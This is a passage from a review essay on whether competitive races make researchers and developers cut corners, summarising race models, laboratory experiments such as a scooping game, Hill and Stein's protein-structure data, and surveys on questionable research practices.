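A race can become less dangerous as it gets closer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states gradually learn how to use a technology safely. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, usually waits. A more hostile state that is not too far behind may gamble on a version it barely understands. If it catches up, the risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

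Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is a safer equilibrium in which the lagging state holds back, and above 20% the leader can hold back as well. An improvement from 18% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Larger improvements reduce the total risk, because states already deploying at full power cannot become more reckless.

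*The IAEA Solution* also models a technology race with external harm. In its model, rivals can sometimes reduce the risk by agreeing that the laggard will give up one kind of technology and the leader will share other discoveries in return.

### When regulating a race helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a race needs rules. In their model, developers must complete a number of steps to win. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their payoff and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but may suffer a setback and lose everything. As in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, successful strategies spread by imitation.

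In a short race where the prize outweighs everything else and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the effect of regulation depends on the chance of a setback. If that chance is below about 33%, two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones, so enforcing precautions would leave both worse off. If it is above about 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. Regulation helps the developers only between these values, where they would all be better off safe but unsafe behaviour still spreads.

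In this model, the setback hurts only the developer who took the risk. If it also hurt the public, the case for regulation would begin at a risk below the model's lower limit of 33%.

### What nobody has measured

Like the results of the quality models, all these results are deductions, not evidence that any real team has cut corners because of a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with history. They argue, for example, that the United States rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed it was far behind. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the comparison is not a test, because they chose the cases to illustrate the model and used only one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information.

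Nobody has measured the main quantities in the models for a real race:

- how much time a team saves by dropping a particular precaution, and how much more likely this makes a disaster
- how much a small lead improves the chance of winning
- how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own
- what share of the damage a team expects to bear
- how accurately teams judge their rivals' progress, and how soon they would notice a rival slowing down

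Several of the results reverse depending on the values of these quantities. For example, whether making companies' capabilities public would make a race safer depends on whether the race's decisiveness is nearer to 2 or to 20, and regulators can currently only guess which it is.

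## Experiments on how competition changes care

Experimenters can measure how strongly real people respond to a rival by giving the same task to two groups, one with a rival and one without. Careless people may prefer competitive work, but if the groups are assigned at random, that preference can't explain the result.

### A research game with scooping

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) tested whether competing with a rival makes people settle for less evidence. The study is a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data existed.

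Players see 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue, and guess which colour is in the majority. They can click on at most one tile a second to reveal its colour. They gain 15 cents for a correct guess and lose 15 cents for a wrong one. The majority colour has 13, 15 or 17 tiles, so the first few tiles revealed can be misleading. If every arrangement of the other 18 tiles were equally likely, a player who had found six yellow tiles and one blue would have about an 88% chance of being right by guessing yellow.

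Players without a rival had 20 minutes to solve as many grids as they could. Players with a rival worked through the same grids as one earlier player and competed against that player's recorded guesses. The new player got nothing for a grid if the earlier player had guessed correctly first, but could still win or lose money on it if the earlier player had guessed wrong.

Of the 260 students in the study, 130 played this basic version. Those with a rival revealed 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their chance of guessing correctly was about 7 percentage points lower (3 to 11). The experimenters gave a student a rival whenever they had an unused recording, so assignment was not strictly random. But students could not choose whether to have a rival, so careless students could not opt into the competitive game.

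The other 130 students had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so they could also beat a rival by working faster. Students with a rival took about as long over each problem as students without one, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small difference. They still revealed 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy again fell by about 7 points. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder at similar tasks, but usually when harder work was the only way to win. Tiokhin and Derex cautiously suggest that the students guessed early because it took less effort than solving the problems faster.

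In this game, a player facing a careful rival does better by hurrying. Each correct guess earns one point and each wrong guess loses one. If the rival is right 90% of the time, a player who guesses just before the rival and is right 88% of the time gains 0.76 points per grid on average. A player who reveals every tile and is always right gains only 0.1, because the rival has already won nine grids out of ten. Against a hasty rival who is right 60% of the time, the patient player gains 0.4, and one who matches the rival's speed and accuracy gains 0.2. A careless rival is therefore a reason to slow down, provided that errors are discovered immediately, which often doesn't happen in science.

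The rivals in the experiment had recorded their guesses without competing against anyone, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides speed up. It may also understate the temptation to rush in science, since a wrong guess lost as much as a right one earned, while journals and employers often reward publications whether or not they are correct. On the other hand, real scientists can switch to a less crowded problem, and a mistake may hold up their own later work.

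### When it makes sense to search less

Competition has an even larger effect when a rival can take the better of two options. *Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game in which two players explore the same pair of options by drawing sample payoffs. The first player to stop chooses an option, and the other gets what is left. *Decisions from experience* (Frey, 2020) reports that the median number of draws in that study was 18 for people searching alone and 1 for people with a rival. The players who chose first still got the better option 58% of the time.

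Frey randomly assigned 277 people to play a version of the game alone or in competition. People took about 14 draws on average when searching alone and 4 when competing. In some problems, one option was slightly better on most draws and there were no rare extreme payoffs. In others, a rare extreme payoff determined which option was better on average. These problems had an easier and a harder version, and people needed more draws to discover the better option in the harder one.

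| Type of problem | Chose the better option when alone | Chose the better option when first to choose against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| No rare payoffs | 90% | 83% |
| Rare extreme payoffs, easier version | 89% | 74% |
| Rare extreme payoffs, harder version | 74% | 62% |

A short search is sensible when a couple of draws are enough to tell the options apart, as in the problems without rare payoffs. It can also be sensible when rivals are likely to act soon. In simulations by Phillips and colleagues, minimal search worked well for players who expected a quick competitor or didn't know how long the competitor would search. The time each draw takes matters too. Competing players in Frey's game had to wait for each other after every draw, and when Frey counted this waiting time, most of them had stopped close to their most efficient point.

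But a short search works badly when the important outcomes are rare. In some of Frey's problems, an option that looked better by 2 points on most draws was worse by 40 points on average, because it occasionally gave a very low payoff. If the low payoff came up one time in ten, for example, someone who drew twice would have an 81% chance of never seeing it, compared with 48% for someone who drew seven times. Frey's players did not search more when rare payoffs mattered, whether they played alone or against a rival. Accidents are also rare and serious, so a laboratory that has skipped a precaution twice without harm has learned very little about the danger.

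Some players also seem to have valued choosing first for its own sake. They rated its importance at 70 out of 100 on average, although most said getting the better option mattered more. Players left with the remaining option in one round were more likely to choose first in the next.

A search that is efficient for these players may still be too short for science. The two players always end up with one option each, so their expected total payoff is the same however little they search. But a scientist who publishes a poorly supported answer leaves other researchers worse informed.

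### What scientists say they would do

Students and online volunteers have no scientific reputation at stake in a game. Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with working scientists, asking them to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. Half, chosen at random, read that they were "fairly confident that another team is working on a very similar project" (a chance above 90%). The other half read that they were fairly confident nobody else was (a chance below 10%).

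The scientists then said how many months they would take to complete the project and submit a paper, on a scale from 0 to 24. They also said whether they would do each of six things first:

- replicate key experiments
- run additional supporting experiments
- review the computer code thoroughly
- review the analysis thoroughly
- proofread the manuscript thoroughly
- review the literature thoroughly

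A "yes" scored 1, a "maybe" 0.5 and a "no" 0, and the average was the respondent's score on the index of checks.

Hill and Stein sent the survey to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete replies. Respondents with a likely rival planned to take 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4% lower on the index. That drop is small, equivalent to about one in five scientists giving up one check. It was somewhat larger, between 5% and 10%, for the two items about running experiments.

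Planned time fell by about a third while the list of checks hardly changed. Some of the scientists may have intended to work longer hours or put other projects aside, which would save months without lowering quality. Others may have intended to do each check less thoroughly, which wouldn't show up in the index because it records only whether a scientist would do the check. The answers don't show how much of the saved time would come from less thorough work.

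A separate question tested whether promising projects make scientists expect more competition. Structural biologists who imagined a paper headed for a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a paper headed for a medium-impact journal in their field.

Hill and Stein also sent the survey to researchers in other fields, from condensed-matter physics to social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 people in all and received 8,237 complete replies. In every field, researchers planned less time for a project when a rival was likely. The index of checks was also lower in 10 of the 11 groups compared, and the difference was statistically significant in 9. The response to a rival therefore extends beyond structural biology, though the link between a project's promise and expected competition was unusually strong there.

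The survey measured stated intentions, and a scientist who plans to finish in 11 months may still take 17. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, which would mean the survey understates the effect on checks. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied in full, and scientists worried about being scooped may have been more willing to reply. Randomly assigning the wording makes the comparison fair among those who replied, but they may not be typical of their fields. Hill and Stein's data on protein structures record what scientists actually did, but lack random assignment.

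### Experiments that measure unsafe acts

These experiments measure how well people check an answer, whether by revealing tiles, sampling payoffs, planning months or proofreading papers. They don't measure safety precautions, because a mistake such as guessing a colour too soon costs the participant 15 cents and hurts nobody.

Probst's *Safety and Insecurity* describes a 2002 laboratory study that manipulated the threat of losing a job, rather than a race or a deadline. Participants facing layoffs broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work than those whose jobs were secure. Probst's summary doesn't give the size of these effects. Workers who fear layoffs may compete to look productive, so the result makes it more plausible that competition weakens precautions. But fear of losing a job could also affect behaviour through stress or resentment.

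Evidence from workplaces is mixed. In food-processing plants where managers expected a smaller workforce to maintain the same output, employees with insecure jobs followed safety rules less and had more accidents. In a glass factory that was campaigning to improve safety, insecure employees worked more safely. Probst proposed that people who fear for their jobs do whatever they think the employer values. In a survey of 136 manufacturing workers, job insecurity was associated with less compliance and more accidents among those who thought the company took safety lightly, and these links were weaker among those who thought it took safety seriously. The survey relied on self-reports collected at one time, so it can't establish causation. If Probst is right, the effect of competition on safety may depend on whether people expect to lose their place for being slow or for being careless.

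*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) measured unsafe choices in a race, but every participant had a rival. The 340 people who completed the experiment played in pairs, each as a company in a race like the one in *To regulate or not*. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

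Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe would beat one who always chose Safe by 13.5 steps to 9. In the riskiest version, that winner would lose everything nine times out of ten. People still chose Unsafe often, and about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the hypothesis Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

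In later exploratory analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. There was weaker evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two main analyses and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe again.

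The experiment can't show that racing made people less safe, because nobody played without a rival. Unsafe also paid more than Safe in every round, even without counting the final prize, so players had a reason to choose it even if they didn't care about winning. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk. An experiment on the effect that matters most for dangerous research would have to randomly assign whether each person has a rival, and let people save time by skipping a precaution that protects someone else.

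## Evidence from thousands of protein-structure races

Structural biologists who work out the shape of a protein leave a dated and scored record of the work, even if they lose a race and never publish a paper. Two papers by Hill and Stein use these records to measure how much a team loses by coming second and how well teams work when a rival is likely. The records cover real rivals and careers, unlike the experiments.

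### What the Protein Data Bank records

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and has grown to more than 150,000. Most journals have required authors to deposit their structures there since the 1990s, so it is a nearly complete record of the field.

The projects are easy to compare because each team sets out to find the structure of a known protein, and about nine in ten use X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and the archive groups proteins with similar chains, so researchers can tell when two teams solved the same protein or a close relative.

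The archive also records when a team deposited the finished structure and when the structure became public, which is usually when the paper appears. Most teams report when they collected their X-ray data. Between deposit and release, competitors can't see the structure or learn that it exists. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure anyway, so the work of a team that gives up after losing a race still becomes public, unlike in most fields.

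Each structure also has objective quality scores. Hill and Stein combine three of them into one index:

- Resolution is the finest detail visible in the X-ray data, much like the resolution of a photograph. Below 1.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), scientists can make out individual atoms. Above 4, they can make out only larger features of the fold.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits the data that the team set aside while building it, usually about a tenth of the total. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
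- Ramachandran outliers are places where the chain bends at an unlikely angle, which usually means a mistake in the model.

The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so a team can't inflate them. Its reports follow standards that the field recommends, and *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* lists several journals that require authors to submit the reports with their manuscripts. The scores measure how well a team did the work, but not how safely it worked or how much the result matters.

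### What second place costs

In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein count a race when two or more teams had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of the structures became public. The winner is the team whose structure came out first. The losers had already finished, so they could not have copied the winner, and they would probably have published first without it. Excluding near-ties, Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all structures from the period.

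In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University worked on the same pair of linked proteins. Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and the archive released it on 19 June, two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

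The typical loser does about as well as Leiden did. The table's figures for losers are the winners' average adjusted by the estimated effect of losing.

| Outcome | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Published a paper | 88% | 85% |
| Published in one of the field's ten leading journals | 32% | 26% |
| Among the most-cited 10% of papers from that year | 15% | 11% |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 23 |

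The losing paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44% of the pair's total. Many economic models of innovation races assume that the loser gets nothing.

Winners and losers differ slightly in ways that could affect these results. For example, 28% of winners came from a university ranked in the world's top 50, compared with 22% of losers. But adjusting for the teams' location, experience and past work reduces the citation gap only from about 25% to 21%. The two groups' structures were also almost equally good, so winners did not win by doing sloppier work.

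Most of the citation penalty comes from differences in where the papers are published. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the losing paper received 16% fewer citations, but the gap was only 4% between papers in the same journal. Of the losing papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Hill and Stein couldn't see rejected manuscripts, but this pattern suggests that editors at leading journals rarely accept a paper once they know it is second.

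Reputation also affects how citations are divided. A well-known team that beats an obscure one receives 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure team that beats a well-known one receives only 46%, less than the team it beat.

Losing a race affects the careers of early-career scientists most. Among scientists who had first published no more than seven years earlier, losers were 12% less likely than winners to publish any biomedical paper in the next five years. Their later work received 34% fewer citations, counting those who had stopped publishing, compared with 16% fewer for more experienced scientists. Losers who kept publishing produced about as many papers as winners. After ten years the differences were smaller and the estimates too imprecise to show whether any effect remained.

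These figures cover teams that had finished their work when they lost. A team still building its model has more to lose but more room to adapt. Such teams took 1.4 years longer to release their structures, often adding more proteins or studying how the protein works, and still received 28% fewer citations than the winner. Teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the data, so the average citation loss from being beaten at any stage is probably higher than 21%.

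### How much scientists fear losing

Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, asking them to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. The 822 respondents estimated the chance that a rival would scoop them before publication, and predicted what would happen to their paper if a rival published in *Science* first.

Promising projects are more likely than average to attract rivals, so the last column covers only races in which one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was scooped soon after depositing.

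| | Scientists' estimate | All data | Most comparable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing the paper | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The two exaggerations multiply. A 27% chance of losing 59% of a paper's citations is an expected loss of about 16%, against about 1% in the most comparable data. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said of the respondents, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they’re probably not."

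Part of the gap may come from how people use the word "scooped". A biologist may feel scooped by any paper that takes the novelty out of a project, while Hill and Stein count only a matching structure. Only 9% of the scientists they contacted replied, and anxious ones may have been more likely to do so. A stronger objection is that citations to a single paper don't measure the damage to a young scientist's later career. Even so, the respondents were too pessimistic on every measure, and their fear could make them hurry more than the real penalty would justify.

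### Important structures are worse

*Race to the Bottom*, the companion paper by Hill and Stein, tests their prediction that scientists do their worst work on the most promising projects. It uses about 20,000 structures, each the first for its protein.

Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by using a statistical model to predict how highly cited its structure would be. The model used facts a scientist could know before starting, such as the type of protein, its species and the number of papers already written about it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but scientists also have to guess when they choose a project. Hill and Stein then compared high-potential structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with low-potential ones at the 10th.

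High-potential structures were about 60% more likely to end in a race (roughly 10% compared with 6%). Teams took nearly two years to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure for a low-potential protein, and about two and a half months less for a high-potential one. The quality of high-potential structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is equivalent to a drop from the median to about the 24th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve.

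The measure of time leaves out crystal growth because it begins when a team collects its X-ray data. Growing good crystals can take longer than everything that follows, and a hurried team can save time there too.

When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same principal investigator, the high-potential ones were still about 0.5 standard deviations lower in quality. This suggests that the drop in quality is not only due to careless scientists choosing glamorous proteins. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant in this comparison.

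### Competition or difficulty

Important proteins may be harder to solve. Crystallographers had already disagreed about whether difficulty explained why leading journals published poorer structures than specialist ones. *Case-controlled structure validation* points out that structures in high-impact journals are larger on average, so a fair comparison has to allow for size. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* argues that difficulty can't explain the pattern, because the quality measure in the analysis it relies on already accounted for complexity.

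In Hill and Stein's data, larger molecules have much worse scores. But size has little to do with potential, and adjusting for it shrinks the quality gap by only about a tenth. Size isn't the only source of difficulty, since a single amino acid can determine whether a protein forms good crystals. But such problems are hard to predict from a protein's type or species, so they are unlikely to occur mainly in the important ones.

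Structural genomics groups provide a stronger test. Since the early 2000s, public funders have paid these groups to solve large numbers of proteins systematically, so that the archive covers more protein shapes. Hill told Kellogg Insight that the American laboratories worked through lists of proteins and weren't encouraged to write lots of papers. In Hill and Stein's data, only 19% of the structures from structural genomics groups led to a paper, compared with 83% of those from other laboratories, so these groups had less reason to worry about publishing first.

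If difficulty alone explained the poor scores, quality should fall equally steeply with potential in both kinds of laboratory. It does not.

| High-potential compared with low-potential structures | Structural genomics groups | Other laboratories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 |

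*Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures* also reports that structural genomics centres produce better structures on average than other laboratories. This proves little by itself, because the centres' proteins tend to be smaller and simpler. However, the two groups do almost equally good work on the least promising proteins, and the difference in quality grows as the proteins become more promising. If better equipment or stricter procedures explained the difference, we would expect to see it for unpromising proteins too.

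The figure of about 0.4 would be too low if structural genomics groups also cared somewhat about priority, which is plausible since they published about a fifth of their structures, so Hill and Stein regard it as conservative. It would be too high if these groups found it easier to drop an awkward protein and move on to the next on the list. The groups also worked on different material. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) reports that they applied their methods to a wide range of novel, uncharacterised proteins, often from little-known microbes. They therefore have fewer high-potential structures to compare.

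A more direct test is to compare structures that ended in a race with those that did not. Teams in races finished about five months sooner, but the quality of their structures was only 0.02 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein reconcile this with their main result by arguing that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, whether or not those rivals exist. A team may hurry to beat a competitor who never appears, or take its time because it doesn't know it has a rival.

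To get round this, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the amount of competition but should not affect quality in any other way. They chose whether the protein comes from humans. Human proteins attract more teams because of their medical uses, and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race. By this method, that much extra competition shortens a project by about two months and lowers its quality by about 0.2 standard deviations.

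The result holds only if human proteins are no harder to solve than others. They are, if anything, slightly simpler by the available measures of size, but they could be harder in ways that size does not capture. The comparison with structural genomics groups is more convincing because it can account for unmeasured differences in difficulty. Hill and Stein's survey experiment, which did assign imaginary rivals at random, also supports the result.

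### Repairing rushed work

A poor structure can still show roughly what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. Hill and Stein cite a rule of thumb that drug designers need a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss the resolution standard, and about 45% miss the R-free standard. *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB* states that substandard structures tangibly harm the biomedical research that relies on them.

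Other scientists often redo the work and improve it. Hill and Stein estimated how good each structure would have been if ordinary laboratories had behaved like structural genomics groups, then searched the archive for later, better versions. These closed about 75% of the gap in quality. Important proteins attract hasty, careless work at first, but also scientists willing to improve on it.

Repairing a rushed structure takes a lot of work because a crystallographer usually can't just improve someone else's. Suppose a team could reach 2.5 ångströms in a year but stops after six months at 3.0. A later team that wants 2.5 needs a full year to grow new crystals, collect new data and build a new model. Together, the two teams work for 18 months on a structure that the first could have finished in 12.

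Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The low estimate is for about 19,000 repeat structures at $80,000 each, and the high one is for about 55,000 at $160,000 each. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost around $3 billion.

The high figure probably overstates the cost of racing because it includes every repeat structure, even those that were no better than the first, and scientists have other reasons to return to a protein, such as seeing it attached to a different molecule. Even the low figure assumes that a careful first attempt would have made the later one unnecessary. X-ray equipment and software improved enormously over these decades, so some scientists would have replaced good old structures anyway. But neither figure includes the harm caused by delay. A better version took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best one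 took 4.1 years. If a poor structure delays a drug by four years, a better structure doesn't help the patients who needed the drug in the meantime.

This record of repair is not very reassuring when haste endangers people. Rushed structures could be repaired because their flaws were visible in a public archive, the same protein could be crystallised again, and someone had a reason to do it. Injuries and escaped pathogens can't be corrected in this way. In a trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, some volunteers accidentally received half doses, a mistake that Hill and Stein think likely arose from extreme time pressure. Running the trial again with new volunteers could have repaired the evidence, but it could not have undone any serious harm from the wrong dose.

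### How far other fields resemble this one

Structural biology is convenient to study partly because it is unusual. A protein structure has one right answer, so a second paper on it adds less than a second paper on, say, the minimum wage, where two teams may use different methods and data. The penalty for losing a race could therefore be larger in structural biology than in economics. It may be smaller than in pure mathematics, because repeating an experiment is much more useful than proving the same theorem twice.

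The field is also secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never shared their findings before publication in a journal. Where researchers share drafts early, they learn about rivals sooner and can change direction or collaborate.

Extra time also tends to improve a protein structure. If a project's quality depends on a sudden insight, an extra month may add nothing, so a race would do less damage.

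A project's promise also had less effect on expected competition in the other sciences that Hill and Stein surveyed. Racing may therefore lower quality in many fields without the harm being as concentrated in the most important work.

Structural biologists hurried even though specialists could see the resolution of their data. Few other fields have a public score for each result. Where careful and careless results are hard to tell apart, a scientist who rushes risks less embarrassment, so racing could have a larger effect than it does in structural biology, and that effect would be much harder to detect.

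Structural biology has changed since 2018, when these data end. AI programs such as AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins from their amino-acid chains in minutes. Being first to determine a structure by experiment may now be worth less, and the remaining races may be over different problems.

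## What scientists say about competition, shortcuts and safety

The protein-structure data show that scientists finish promising projects sooner and do them less well, but they don't show which checks scientists skip or why. When other researchers asked scientists directly, many said that competition makes them and their colleagues secretive and sometimes careless. In large surveys, pressure to publish is modestly linked to questionable research methods but not clearly linked to fraud. These surveys provide very little evidence about safety.

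### What 51 scientists described

*The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) reports on six group discussions held in 2002 with 51 scientists at major American research universities. The researchers recruited people from the biomedical, clinical, biological and behavioural sciences through university websites, aiming to reflect the scientists who receive a first research grant or a postdoctoral award from the National Institutes of Health. Three groups consisted of associate professors, and three of postdocs, research fellows and assistant professors. The members of each group came from different departments so that they would speak more freely.

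The moderators asked about work, ethical norms, success and careers. They didn't ask about competition, but participants brought it up constantly. Three of the researchers coded the transcripts independently and agreed on six themes: strategic game-playing, less open sharing, sabotaging others' ability to use one's work, interference with peer review, damaged relationships, and careless or questionable research.

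One associate professor kept the data for the next two or three papers in reserve, and put things in the first paper to tempt competitors into making fools of themselves. A scientist in an early-career group said that people "omit tiny little details" from publications because rivals constantly steal ideas from small laboratories. Another scientist's principal investigator wanted a manuscript almost finished before anyone presented the work at a conference, because otherwise a huge laboratory could put five or six postdocs on the idea and publish first.

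Competition also affected how scientists reviewed each other's work. One participant had trained under a senior scientist who received a rival's manuscript to review and delayed the review because the rival would have beaten his laboratory to the result. The participant and a colleague quietly stalled their own experiments so that the laboratory would not benefit from the delay. They did not complain, because they thought it would end their careers.

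The clearest account of a shortcut came from a scientist deciding whether to repeat an experiment with a second set of controls. The work would take three months and delay publication by at least six, and by then a bigger laboratory might have published the same thing. "If you don't get it published in a timely fashion, someone else will," the scientist said. The scientist faced the same choice between speed and quality that Hill and Stein describe in their model.

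Some shortcuts did not involve a rival. One scientist got a result three times in one week, failed to repeat it the next week, and published it anyway because the head of department wanted more publications that year.

Group discussions like these can show how competition leads to careless work, but not how often it does. The 51 scientists were not a random sample, people in a group tend to echo each other, and several of the stories were about other people. The discussions were also part of a study of research integrity, so questions about norms and rules encouraged stories of people breaking them. None of the scientists mentioned a good effect of competition on their own work, although Anderson and colleagues expect that some would have if asked.

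### How many scientists worry about being scooped

Hagstrom (1974) surveyed American scientists in *Competition in Science* and found that more than 60% had been scooped at least once, meaning that someone else had published their discovery first. About a third were concerned that it would happen to their current work. Scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to have been scooped, but young scientists and those who had already been scooped were more likely to worry about it.

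Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, compared Hagstrom's 1966 survey with one from 1998. Respondents to both answered the question "How concerned are you that you might be anticipated in your current research?" and said how safe they felt discussing their current work with others doing similar work. In the table, scientists count as worried if they were at least slightly concerned, which is probably why the 1966 figures are much higher than Hagstrom's one-third. They count as guarded if they did not feel safe talking to everyone in their area.

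| Field | Worried, 1966 | Worried, 1998 | Guarded, 1966 | Guarded, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% | 55% | 87% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| All three | 64% | 74% | 49% | 72% |

The rise in worry came largely from biology, while secrecy grew in all three fields. The 1998 survey is much weaker than Hagstrom's, however. It had a response rate of 51%, and only 202 of its respondents were eligible for the comparison. Hagstrom had 1,947 respondents in six fields and a response rate of 89%. He also sampled scientists at universities with graduate programmes, while the 1998 survey used the membership lists of professional societies. The small changes in mathematics could easily be due to chance.

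Hong and Walsh found that worry about being scooped predicted secrecy better than patents or industry funding, which many people had blamed for its growth. The odds that a scientist was more guarded roughly doubled with each step up a four-point scale of concern, and the link was about three times as strong in biology as in mathematics and physics. Scientists with industry funding were also more secretive, but those who worked with industry scientists were less so. These results come from a single survey, so they can't establish that worry causes secrecy. If it does, worry could make races worse even in fields like structural biology, where scientists exaggerate the danger of being scooped, because teams that hide their plans can't agree to work on different things.

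### Pressure to publish and questionable practices

Questionable research practices are shortcuts and distortions that fall short of fraud, such as leaving a study's flaws out of the paper. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reported on the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. The survey invited researchers in every field and at every rank, and 6,813 completed it. The team could calculate the response rate reliably only for the eight institutions that supported the survey, where it was 21%.

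Respondents rated how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable practices over the previous three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). About 51% rated at least one practice 5 or higher. The most common were failing to submit sound studies with negative results (17.5%) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17%).

To ask about fabrication (making up data) and falsification (manipulating data or materials), the survey used a technique in which chance partly determines each answer, so a "yes" doesn't reveal what that person did. Researchers can still estimate the rate for the whole group, and they estimated that about 8% had done one or the other at least once.

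The survey also measured how much pressure respondents felt from having to publish and from depending on grants, and how competitive they considered their field. The next table shows how the odds changed for a respondent one standard deviation higher on each scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Scale | Odds of at least one frequent questionable practice | Odds of fabrication or falsification |
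|---|---|---|
| Publication pressure | 22% higher (14% to 30% higher) | 9% higher (25% lower to 59% higher) |
| Funding pressure | 1% higher (6% lower to 8% higher) | 6% higher (26% lower to 54% higher) |
| Competitiveness of the field | 4% higher (2% lower to 12% higher) | 13% higher (21% lower to 62% higher) |

Publication pressure is clearly linked only to questionable practices, and that link is modest. For a respondent at average risk, 22% higher odds would raise that risk from about 51% to 56%. The intervals for fabrication and falsification are so wide that pressure could have a larger effect on them, or none.

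Rivalry may still be harmful despite the weak result for competitiveness, because each estimate holds the other scales constant. If rivalry leads to bad practice by making people feel that they must publish, that effect appears in the estimate for publication pressure. The survey also had no question about whether respondents thought another team was working on the same problem.

*Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026) reports similar results from a newer survey of 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had volunteered for further research after an earlier survey. The response rate was 19%. Researchers who felt more pressure to publish reported more questionable practices, though the effect was again small. Funding pressure had no clear link to these practices, and career ambition had no clear direct link. Researchers who wanted fame and esteem reported more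 of them, while those who wanted to improve the quality and impact of their results reported fewer. The result for fame is relevant to races because the priority rule rewards scientists with recognition, but Brooker's measure of that motive also covered social and political goals.

### Evidence against a link with misconduct

Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, used published papers rather than surveys, which depend on what people are willing to admit. They compared each of 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011, usually for misconduct, with papers published next to it in the same journal. They did the same for 2,226 papers with corrections, which they treated as a sign of integrity because authors usually volunteer them.

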